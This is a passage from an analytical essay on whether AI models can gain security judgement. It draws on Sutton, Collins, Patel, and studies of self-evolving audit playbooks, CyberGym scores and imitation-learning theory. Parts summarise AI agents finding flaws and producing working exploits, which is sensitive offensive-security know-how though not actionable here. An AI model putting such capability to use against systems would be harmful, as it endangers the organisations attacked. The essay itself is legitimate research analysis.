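In Ptacek's summary of the lesson, all that mattered was the amount of data and computing power. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods he thinks can keep improving with more computation, and he wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model that has absorbed the documented bug classes does contain what people have discovered, but pretraining is arguably still the kind of learning he recommends, because nobody wrote those classes into the model by hand. In his clearest example of success, Go programs became strong partly by playing against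 themselves. This supports giving models a great deal of practice at least as much as giving them more text.

Sutton's cases also have clear tests of success, which many security decisions lack, and no amount of computation can supply a missing local fact. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025), who reprinted Sutton's essay, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. Finding an overflow is clearly such a problem, but Sutton's history gives no reason to think that weighing a hospital's downtime against the chance of an attack is one too.

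### Techniques that nobody has published

Ptacek spent a week trying his argument on veteran researchers, and reports that none disagreed with its direction. One friend at a large software company thought that layers of defence would keep flaws hard to exploit even after they became easy to find. The more important objection came from the person he calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, who accepts that agents will produce working attacks on nearly everything but considers those attacks variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been documented, and it is an open question whether agents can reproduce them.

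This is the argument from experience again, with the attacker as the expert. Ptacek concedes that it leaves room for people at the very top of the field, but he replies that most exploit development is not new science. Deep insight and knowing the right people sometimes matter, but so do luck, determination, ordinary programming skill and familiarity with what others have published. The findings with the most impact in his own career tended to be boring.

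This is a reasonable defence of his forecast about *most* research, although it rests on his recollection of his own work. It does not show that models will match the best researchers. For that, he would need to argue that agents can rediscover unpublished techniques, which he could have done from his own premises. People presumably found those techniques by experimenting on programs, which agents can also do, and a working exploit is as good a test of an unpublished technique as of a published one. Only results can show whether agents can find such techniques by search at a reasonable cost.

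The security blogger jericho accepts most of this in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, but his doubt is about speed. He agrees that it "remains to be seen" whether models can find the flaws that sell for a million dollars or more, but says attackers seldom need them. The testers companies hire to break into their networks still succeed with old, familiar methods. Layered defences against memory errors also don't protect a website that lets a stranger send commands to its database.

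Jericho is less convincing on how hard the results are to get. He says they require considerable time training a model on specific data, whereas Ptacek describes a general model and a script that anyone could write in 15 minutes. Jericho's evidence is a trial of ChatGPT "just a couple years ago". He asked it to find a simple kind of web flaw, and every one it reported was false, some of them in files that did not exist. That was a fair reason for scepticism then, but it is weak evidence about the models Ptacek was describing.

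Others expect that people will always do some of the work. Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher* bases this on how attack techniques develop. Writing past the end of a buffer was at first only a way to crash a program. Then somebody worked out how to use it to redirect the program, and others taught, refined and eventually automated the technique. The writer expects models to eliminate the easier flaws over a decade or more, leaving those rare and obscure enough to need human curiosity and persistence. He also doubts that AI will reliably invent new kinds of attack before people do.

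The history is sound, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Some flaws will probably survive whatever models do, but people may not be able to find them either. The writer's only reason for expecting invention to remain with people is that it has until now, and he describes his view as a bet.

The case for a lasting human role is stronger if it accepts that models will find the flaws. A blogger who writes as The Reformed Analyst replied to Ptacek that finding flaws was never the main difficulty, because organisations already have more findings than they can use. More accurate discovery may add to the work, since staff can no longer shorten the queue by discarding false reports. People's work therefore shifts to confirming which flaws matter in a particular environment and deciding what to do about them. This is much closer to security judgement than the dispute over exploits is.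 But The Reformed Analyst, who is paid to write material for security vendors, does not claim that people will always be better at it. Some tools can already determine, with decent accuracy, which flaws are exploitable and urgent in a given environment. On this account, security teams will insist on a human decision only until the products have proved reliable.

### Whether developers trained for security skill

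Models that are good at finding flaws may have gained that skill through general improvement, without anyone aiming at it. If so, tasks that nobody knows how to score, such as ranking repairs by risk, might improve too. Alternatively, developers may have produced the skill through practice on security tasks with automatic tests, in which case progress may stop at tasks without such tests. The claim that scaling will bring models to expert level across *all* of security judgement depends on something like the first explanation.

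The best evidence for the first is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train it on security-related tasks, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

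Anthropic's earlier *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) says that previous Claude models gained their security skills as a by-product of making generally useful assistants, but that Anthropic did not want to rely on general progress alone and had assigned a small team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing flaws. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months before, on many security measures. Some of that gain may have come from general improvement, because the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the team's work. It is also unclear how much of that work carried over into Mythos Preview, so even if that model was "not trained on security tasks", some of its skill may have come from security training done for earlier models.

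OpenAI launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports that OpenAI calls it the first model it has trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. Because of this training, a good security result from the model is weak evidence of what general improvement alone would have produced.

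Even if Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is exactly right, it does not show that text is enough, because training in coding and autonomous behaviour probably included many scored attempts at programming tasks. Looking for security flaws is close to debugging, so the statement is good evidence that skill can spread from one testable task to a similar one, but much weaker evidence that it spreads to decisions with no test.

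Repairing flaws would be a useful intermediate case, because a model has to infer both what the code is supposed to do and what is wrong with it. Anthropic reports that 15 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's repairs were equivalent to human ones, and suggests that this ability is also emerging from general progress. Claude did the grading, and a repair can be correct without resembling the human version, so the true success rate could be quite different. More importantly, the team had set out to improve the model's ability to repair flaws, so the result cannot show how much of that ability would have emerged without that effort.

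### Expertise learned from conversation

The sociology of science offers a different reason to think that models could do without experience of their own. Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the understanding that people gain from long conversation with practitioners, and contrast it with "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins says that people with interactional expertise can't do the work but can make judgements and inferences "on a par" with those who can.

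Collins tested this on himself with the gravitational-wave physicists, although he could not do their calculations or help build their equipment. Collins (2016) recounts in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that one physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

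Collins took a more elaborate test in 2015, after several years of much less contact with the field. Its eight questions included what kind of telescope astronomers should use to follow up a detection and why. Eight other people answered them too: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored all 72 answers in random order, from one point for not knowing the field to four for knowing it, so each person could score at most 32.

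| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists placed Collins close to their colleagues and well above scientists outside the field. Markers new to the subject could hardly tell anyone apart. A model's security advice may likewise impress a layperson without showing any expertise.

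The tests were small and involved one unusually committed man. They also required explanations, and a person may explain a field well without being able to make good decisions in it under pressure. But they count against the first step of the argument from experience, that expert judgement depends on having handled particular cases. The specialists judged Collins entirely on written answers, which language models can also produce.

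Collins nevertheless denies that language models acquire expertise in this way, partly because reading differs from conversation. He found that the astronomers and astrophysicists did little better than the social scientists, even though the most successful of them said their answers drew on seminars, papers they had reviewed and popular articles. That suggests occasional reading is a poor substitute for belonging to the community, but the implications are less clear for a model that has read nearly everything the community has published.

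Collins also found that interactional expertise fades. One question was why a future detector should be underground. He thought the physicists had the answer wrong, then discovered that they had changed their minds over the previous decade without his noticing. A short conversation could fix a mistake like that, and an up-to-date document could do the same for a model. Knowing whom to believe was harder to recover. In the first two days after the detection that became his subject, he saved emails from 45 people, only 20 of whom he knew even roughly. He could not tell how seriously to take what the others wrote. Security teams face the same difficulty when a stranger reports a flaw, although a record of that person's earlier reports would give a model some of the knowledge Collins lacked.

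Collins and Thorne also argue that a model relying on patterns in published text would reject truly new ideas along with the nonsense, because new ideas barely appear in that text. They accept that such a model might learn something like physicists' sense of which papers to ignore. But physicists know that they may be overlooking "an unknown Einstein" and sometimes give a wild idea a brief hearing. This difference is smaller than it sounds. The physicists dismissed the fringe paper partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and dismissing papers for those reasons would exclude many newcomers too.

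Collins and Thorne, surprisingly, nearly agree with Ptacek about one kind of work. They say that researchers in some sciences agree so completely about methods that progress becomes a matter of solving large numbers of set puzzles, limited only by time and resources. They see no reason why machines should not contribute there. Ptacek says vulnerability researchers spend 80 per cent of their time on giant jigsaw puzzles. Collins and Thorne find it very hard to see how computers could help at the other extreme, in subjects such as the science of Covid lockdowns, where the right answer depends on moral codes and on how people will behave. Deciding how much disruption a hospital should accept to repair a flaw is a similar problem.

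Their argument is about systems whose knowledge comes from what people have written. An agent that runs a program, sees it crash and tries again also gets information from the program itself, without needing the literature or access to experts' conversations.

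## The case that machines can gain experience of their own

A third group accepts that text is not enough but doesn't think the missing experience has to be human. An agent that attacks a program, fails and tries again has handled a case and seen how it turned out. If experience means only that, machines can have far more of it than any person. The disagreement is then about which cases machines can practise on and how much they retain.

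### Learning from consequences

Sutton, whose essay on the bitter lesson Ptacek cites, is a leading advocate of this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede to sceptics that imitating people can make a model competent at many things but probably can't take it past human ability in many important areas. They also think developers will soon run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model. They propose that agents produce their own data by acting and observing the results, so that the data improves as the agent does.

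Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using a formal proving system to check them. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton care most about where the reward comes from. If an expert rates a model's advice before anyone acts on it, the model can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. For instance, a person who eats a cake gives a better signal about the recipe than an expert who only reads it. In security, a senior analyst's approval of a triage decision is a judgement like the expert's, while an investigation that later finds an intruder is a grounded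 signal. A model trained on approval can learn to agree with analysts, but it has little chance of outperforming them unless it is trained on outcomes.

Silver and Sutton claim the world has no shortage of signals that could serve as rewards, and they list dozens, including costs, error rates and profits. Security has fewer than the list suggests, because a year without a breach is weak evidence that the decisions behind it were good. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulated games with precise rewards but did not progress to open-ended problems. They suggest a reward function that combines several signals to suit the user's goal and adjusts to the user's feedback. But a hospital that wants to stay secure without interrupting care would need a reward function that weighs downtime against an attack that may never come, which is the judgement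 the model was supposed to learn. The essay is a forecast, and its evidence comes mainly from mathematics, games and coding.

### Learning on the job

The other argument for machine experience starts from a complaint about current models. In a post for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel says their fundamental problem is the lack of continual learning, meaning they don't get better at a job by doing it. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and pick clips from his interviews. The models were mediocre at this and didn't improve, whereas his human editors noticed many small things and got better.

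Patel compares the situation to a way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch. Patel thinks no notes, however good, would produce a saxophonist. He grants that a model can pick up his preferences during a session, but says it loses them when the session ends.

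*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) gives an example closer to security. At a dinner, a biologist told Patel that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answers that nobody will build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. Security analysts face the same problem when a backup on one company's network looks like data theft.

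Experts disagree about how serious this is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said there was some evidence against Patel's view. Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply to Patel's first post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, says the gap is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own success and need many more examples, but he says they are improving in both respects. Another reply predicts that the first solution will be clumsy, with developers retraining a model on data from its work every week, and eventually every day.

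Patel is more specific in a later essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He considers the possibility that models won't need to change their parameters to learn on the job. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a model with a large enough context could perhaps hold all six months of experience. He doubts this will be enough, partly because storing everything takes too much memory and partly because people learn by compressing what they see. The systems that already learn from use have had to learn the same thing from a huge number of people. One coding tool, for example, uses over 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits programmers accept. Patel had seen no product that learned different things for different users.

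Patel thinks on-policy self-distillation might help. After a long session, developers train the model to make the same predictions without the session in its context as it makes with it. This moves what the model learned during the session into its parameters and doesn't require an automatic test of success. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work beside someone for a week and, if that person gives it a thumbs up, absorb what it learned.

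In security, an analyst may give the thumbs up long before anyone knows whether the model was right. For example, an analyst can approve a week of closed alerts and discover months later that one of them was an intrusion. By then the model would have learned the mistake, much as the physician in Kahneman and Klein's example grew more confident while he spread typhoid. Distillation can preserve what a model concluded from its cases, but someone still has to find out whether those conclusions were right.

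### What each kind of experience leaves behind

Machines can currently gain or borrow experience in three main ways, which differ in what remains after a case is closed.

| Route | What remains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic test | Changed parameters, which every copy of the model shares | Facts about one organisation; reasons that a person could read |
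| Notes or procedures that the system revises after each case | Text that people and other models can read | Anything the model cannot put into words |
| Access to an organisation's records | The records, which stay with the organisation; the model itself is unchanged | Anything nobody recorded |

Reinforcement learning suits tasks like the buffer overflow, where a crash shows that an attempt worked. Patel adds that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. He uses this to explain why models have been slow to master ordinary websites. It's easy to check whether an agent bought the right item, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept trying the same checkout. Developers can give each of a thousand agents its own copy of a program to attack, but they can't copy a real company during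 a break-in, with staff who answer the phone and an intruder who reacts.

Written notes are much cheaper, and they let a person inspect what the system has learned and delete a bad lesson. They are also what the teacher in Patel's saxophone example gives the next student. Patel expects a text summary to lose too much outside software engineering, and says that even a coding agent would reverse a hard-won improvement because the summary left out why it was made.

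Access to records gives a model other people's experience instead of its own. This is the quickest way to supply local knowledge, such as which of a company's servers run backups at night, but the records may show only that someone closed an alert. An agent that handled the alert itself could ask the server's owner for an explanation and save the whole exchange. If the organisation lets them ask such questions, machines may end up with a fuller record of routine cases than human analysts ever kept.

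### A playbook written by the system that uses it

*Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on written experience. Its system, EvoHunt, keeps the model and its tools fixed and changes only a playbook, an initially empty set of text files on how to look for flaws. An audit agent examines a program with a known flaw but is not told about the flaw. An evaluator compares the agent's findings with the published advisory, and a reviser edits the playbook to correct any mistakes. EvoHunt then tests the old and new versions on the next batch of cases and bases further changes on the better one. People wrote the agents' basic instructions and the scoring rules, but the agents wrote everything in the playbook.

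Wang and colleagues used 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025 for this practice and tested the finished playbooks on 371 from January to April 2026. All the advisories concerned serious flaws that an attacker could exploit without special conditions and that researchers could reproduce on their own machines. A run counted as a match only if it found the same root cause as the advisory. Findings received the highest grade if they included a working attack that produced the full harm.

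| Model | Playbook | Matches out of 371 | With a full working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Empty | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | Empty | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Empty | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GPT-5.4 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GLM-5.1 | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Empty | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GPT-5.4 | 7 | 3 |
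| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GLM-5.1 | 17 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 clearly gained from its playbook. GLM-5.1's six extra matches could easily be chance, although the rise in working attacks is more convincing. The best score was only 11.3 per cent, but it understates what the agents found, because they got no credit for real flaws other than the one in the advisory. One agent missed its target but found a different flaw that a later advisory confirmed. EvoHunt has also led to 28 confirmed reports of flaws in 18 projects.

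The most relevant result for security judgement concerns false reports. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of findings that the automatic judge had rated as serious but that matched no advisory. With an empty playbook, 29 per cent of GPT-5.4's were false, and with its own playbook none of 25 were. That playbook had come to include common false positives for each type of flaw and the evidence a finding needs before the agent reports it. This looks much like what people learn from having their mistakes corrected. But with a sample of only 25, the true rate could be one in ten. GLM-5.1's false reports stayed at about 45 per cent, so practice does not always reduce them.

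The playbooks also helped weaker models, which bears directly on Patel's saxophone example. The two Qwen models had no part in writing the playbooks, yet most of their scores rose when they were given one. The GLM-5.1 playbook helped more than the GPT-5.4 one, and Wang and colleagues think this is because it spells out steps that the other leaves implicit. It repeatedly instructs the agent to list every possible target and to carry on after finding a flaw. They conclude that a meaningful part of a strong model's advantage in auditing can be written down as explicit rules. However, each Qwen model also practised on training cases, and a reviser turned its failures there into a supplement to the playbook, so the scores reflect the combined effect of the playbook and the supplement. The team also did not try either playbook on the other strong model.

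Another reason for caution is that each playbook came from a single training run, so another run might have turned out differently. GPT-5.4 also judged every result, including its own, though people checked its verdicts for consistency and examined a sample. In roughly 2 to 7 per cent of cases, an agent found the target with an empty playbook but missed it with the finished one, perhaps because the playbook led it to look elsewhere. Memorised advisories are a smaller worry, because the training data for GPT-5.4 and both Qwen models ended before the test period, and GLM-5.1's extended only into the first month of that period.

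A larger limitation is that Wang and colleagues excluded flaws that depend on live cloud services or on conditions found only in production. This made fair scoring possible, but it removed the kind of local facts that separate the sheltered buffer overflow from the exposed one. The reviser also had the right answer for all 813 practice cases. Few human analysts get feedback that complete, and an agent working inside a company wouldn't either.

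### Stored records on CyberGym

TrendAI, a security vendor, makes a much bolder claim for accumulated experience. In *Ranked First on CyberGym*, it says its system solved 97 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Each of the 1,507 tasks supplies a program with a known flaw and a description of the flaw. The system must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. TrendAI's copy of the August 2026 leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent.

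TrendAI gives much of the credit to its stored records, which include more than 12,500 entries about past work and 15,500 inputs that had demonstrated earlier flaws. It compares systems without such a store to expert testers who lose their notes after every job. The records are clearly useful for fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing works much better when it starts from an input that broke something similar.

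But the 97 per cent figure comes from the vendor, and the systems differed in much more than the records. TrendAI combined seven models from four companies and had them challenge one another's findings. About 30 per cent of its solutions used no language model. It also developed the system over 60 rounds, and each result changed which methods the system would try next. The store covers more than 180 projects and the benchmark covers 188, so some of the records may come from earlier attempts at the benchmark. In that case, the score would partly measure performance on tasks the system had already attempted.

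TrendAI does not report running the same system with an empty store, as Wang and colleagues did with an empty playbook, so its results don't show how much the records contributed. It also gives no score for its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, on its own. Sangfor, a rival company, reached 93.2 per cent without TrendAI's archive, which suggests that good engineering accounts for much of the lead. TrendAI claims that a better system adds 50 percentage points, but the gap between its system and the two models is about 13 points.

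The benchmark also leaves out much of the judgement, because someone has already confirmed that each flaw is real and described it. TrendAI itself notes that a crash in a test does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

### Where practice runs short

An agent can practise on a simulated company, but the simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. They may add a firewall and a few hundred user accounts but leave out the import job that skips a check, because they don't know that such jobs exist. An agent trained there could become very good at defending networks without such flaws. Patel speculates in the later Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models might build their own practice worlds from what they encounter at work, a process he calls dreaming. EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games, did something similar, simulating dozens of games for each step of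 the real one. With two hours of real play, it would probably beat a human beginner. But Patel points out that the whole world is much harder to simulate than a game. A model's own simulation will also leave out whatever the model has failed to detect.

Models also have trouble learning from slow outcomes, such as those of leaving a flaw unrepaired until spring. Patel asks how anyone would train a model to win court cases or build a business, when each attempt may take months or years. Disputed outcomes are also hard to learn from. Wang and colleagues found that a maintainer may regard a reported weakness as intended behaviour, because the software is meant only for trusted users. Whether a model was rewarded for that report would depend on whose view its developers adopted.

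Developers could still hope that skill gained on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. Patel describes this as the AI companies' main bet and considers it an open question. One reason for doubt is Amodei's remark that models may do worse when a job needs a longer context than they trained on. If practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, it may not prepare a model to run a three-week incident response. Patel allows, though, that he may be reading too much into the remark.

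Even where practice works, it may be expensive. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain comparable to one generation of GPT models. Ord worked from OpenAI's charts of scores on a mathematics competition. Giving a model 100 times more computing power per answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same rise through reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times more training. So if a gain requires $k$ times more computing power per answer, it requires roughly $k^2$ times more reinforcement learning. Other researchers had estimated that one GPT generation is worth about a thousandfold increase per answer, and

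$$k^2 = 1{,}000^2 = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Ord thinks the early gains were cheap only because companies had been spending so little on reinforcement learning, and that this advantage was nearly gone by October 2025.

The estimate depends on a few points from public charts, and Patel says that nobody has published a well-fitted trend for these returns. People optimistic about the method answer the worry about cost by saying that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Greenblatt makes a similar point, and expects developers to overcome inefficient learning with more practice tasks and far more data than any person could use. A security team that only wants fewer false reports also doesn't need a whole GPT generation of general improvement. Wang and colleagues spent roughly $1,400 on subscriptions to develop both of their playbooks, without changing any model parameters.

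## What a model can recover from many people's records

Even a model that learns by practice starts from people's records, and for decisions that nobody knows how to score, those records may be most of what it has. Thousands of people with different skills and blind spots wrote them, and pretraining teaches the model to imitate them all. How the model's judgement compares with the average contributor's depends on what kinds of mistakes the contributors make and on what they knew but did not write down.

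### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ask when a model that only imitates experts can outperform the best of them. Suppose $k$ experts answer the same questions, and write $f_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. A perfect imitator ends up with their average,

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

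Each answer earns a reward, and the model "transcends" its experts if its average reward is higher than that of every one of them.

By the first theorem, if the model draws its answers at random in the proportions given by $\bar f$, its average reward is the mean of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward. More data or a larger model would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

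The result changes if the model draws its answers differently. Language models have a temperature setting, $\tau$, which controls how strongly they favour the likeliest answer. Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$f_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\bar f(y \mid x)/\tau)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\bar f(y' \mid x)/\tau)}.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the model puts nearly all the probability on the answer with the highest average, so its output is in effect a majority vote among its experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model outperforms the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the majority vote does.

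They describe two cases in which it does. In one, a single expert usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks at random, and the model learns the right answer and discards the random ones. In the other, several experts are each good at one part of the subject and guess at random elsewhere. Their guesses are spread over many answers, so the informed answer stands out. The proofs assume that all the experts face the same range of questions, that each expert is equally likely to answer any of them, and that training covers every question in the test. None of these conditions holds exactly for security analysts in different companies.

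Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on human games from lichess.org, leaving out players above a certain rating. The training text contained only moves and results, not the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform those players.

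Most of the gain came from a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, a vote removes the blunders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random slips. They found that the stronger group's moves varied less, which fits this explanation, although they could measure the variety only in common positions.

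If security is similar, a model that imitates analysts could avoid the lapses of those who are tired or hurried, but it would stop improving where the whole profession is weak. Zhang and colleagues also caution that they found no evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could devise.

### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

A short calculation shows how much depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose 101 experts judge whether an outsider can exploit a flaw, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are, which has probability

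$$P = \sum_{j=51}^{101} \binom{101}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{101-j}.$$

A majority vote cancels out errors that are scattered among experts but reinforces errors they share. If each expert is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken rule, the majority's accuracy falls to about 2 per cent.

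The calculation also depends on the experts being independent. If the 101 opinions come from five independent sources, each right 60 per cent of the time and each copied equally often, the majority is right only about 68 per cent of the time. Copying is a concern in security. When NVD staff give a flaw a 10 because its publisher supplied no details, every website that repeats the score adds a vote without adding information. A model trained on those pages could assign high confidence to a score that was only a placeholder.

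Errors are hardest to correct by combining many people's answers when the question is yes-or-no, because everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested an easier case. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who had some of the facts right and the rest corrupted at random, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each had only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered over many names, so the right answer could be the most common one even if few experts gave it. Naming the cause of an outage from a long list is a bit like this, but deciding whether an alert is real is a yes-or-no question.

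### Finding the right expert, and combining two of them

Abreu and colleagues call this removal of scattered error "skill denoising", and describe two other ways in which an imitator can outperform its sources. In "skill selection", the model reproduces whichever expert knows the subject. Someone who has studied font libraries for years mostly writes about font libraries, so a model that imitates what people write about them will mostly imitate that person. For two experts $a$ and $b$, this can beat both of them only if

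$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over test questions, $r_x(f_a)$ is the reward that expert $a$ can expect on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, whoever knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it. In the simulations, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts, the model still became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects.

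The public record probably meets this condition better for flaws than for decisions about risk. People who publish a detailed account of a flaw have usually found or reproduced it. But anyone can publish advice on which flaws to fix first, including companies with a product to sell, and the engineer who knows a hospital's network best may publish nothing.

"Skill generalisation" means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one engineer may know that an import job passes customer names on without checking them, and another may know that the receiving program copies names into a fixed buffer. Abreu and colleagues tested this with two-step questions that each required facts from two different experts. A model with one billion parameters recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 per cent of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20 per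 cent for a simple shortcut. Rephrasing the training facts in several ways raised the score to 37 per cent, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60 per cent.

Abreu and colleagues report that larger models did little better in preliminary tests. They also cite work by Press and colleagues in which the gap between knowing the parts and combining them did not shrink as models grew. This suggests that for flaws like van der Baan's coupon flaw, where several teams' assumptions clash, using more computing power for each answer may help more than adding parameters. The evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards, and each experiment supplied the two facts in advance. In a real shop, nobody may have written down either fact. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover discovering new skills.

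### When the record omits the reason

In the examples so far, the records contained the right answer, at least in pieces. But for the two deployments of the faulty name function, the code alone does not determine the answer. Suppose an archive holds many cases with this code. In 70 per cent of them the flaw was harmless, because another program checked every name first, and in the other 30 per cent an attacker could use it. The archive contains the code and the outcome, but not whether the check existed.

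A model trained on this archive can learn that the flaw is harmless with probability 0.7. If it must give one answer, its best choice is always "harmless", and it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. In general, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach from inputs $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\Big],$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of outcome $y$ given those inputs, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over cases. This is the irreducible error. The size of the model does not appear in the formula, and neither does the number of cases. Another ten million cases would only show more precisely that the figure is 70 per cent.

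Lowering the temperature helps up to a point. If "harmless" is the right answer in 70 per cent of cases, a model that gives that answer at random 70 per cent of the time is wrong in $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42$ per cent of cases, and one that always gives the likelier answer is wrong in 30 per cent. A vote among many such models does not lower the error rate further, because they all make the same mistakes.

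Supplying the missing fact removes the error completely, and even an unreliable source for that fact reduces the error a great deal. If an equipment database is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a deployment is sheltered, for sheltered and unsheltered deployments alike, a model that follows the database is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. In this example, one query to a flawed database reduces the error more than any amount of additional training on the archive would.

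The error rate also understates the problem, because security judgement includes deciding what to do. Suppose a repair costs one unit, an unrepaired exposed deployment eventually leads to a loss of $C$ units, and a sheltered one leads to no loss. A model that can't tell whether a deployment is exposed should recommend the repair whenever $0.3C > 1$, or when the loss is more than about 3.3 times the cost of the repair. Most break-ins are probably worse than that, so the model should recommend every repair, and the organisation wastes work on the seven in ten that are unnecessary instead of missing attacks.

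### The constant in a scaling law

Researchers often summarise the effect of scaling pretraining in a formula like this:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token on new text, $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. $E$ is the loss that would remain if $N$ and $D$ grew without limit. If $a$ were one third, multiplying the number of parameters by eight would halve the second term but leave $E$ unchanged.

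In the archive example, the loss on the word that gives the outcome can fall no lower than

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.61.$$

If every case also included the missing fact, the minimum would be zero. The constant therefore depends on the inputs and is not a permanent limit on language models. Giving a model better context moves it to a different curve with a lower constant.

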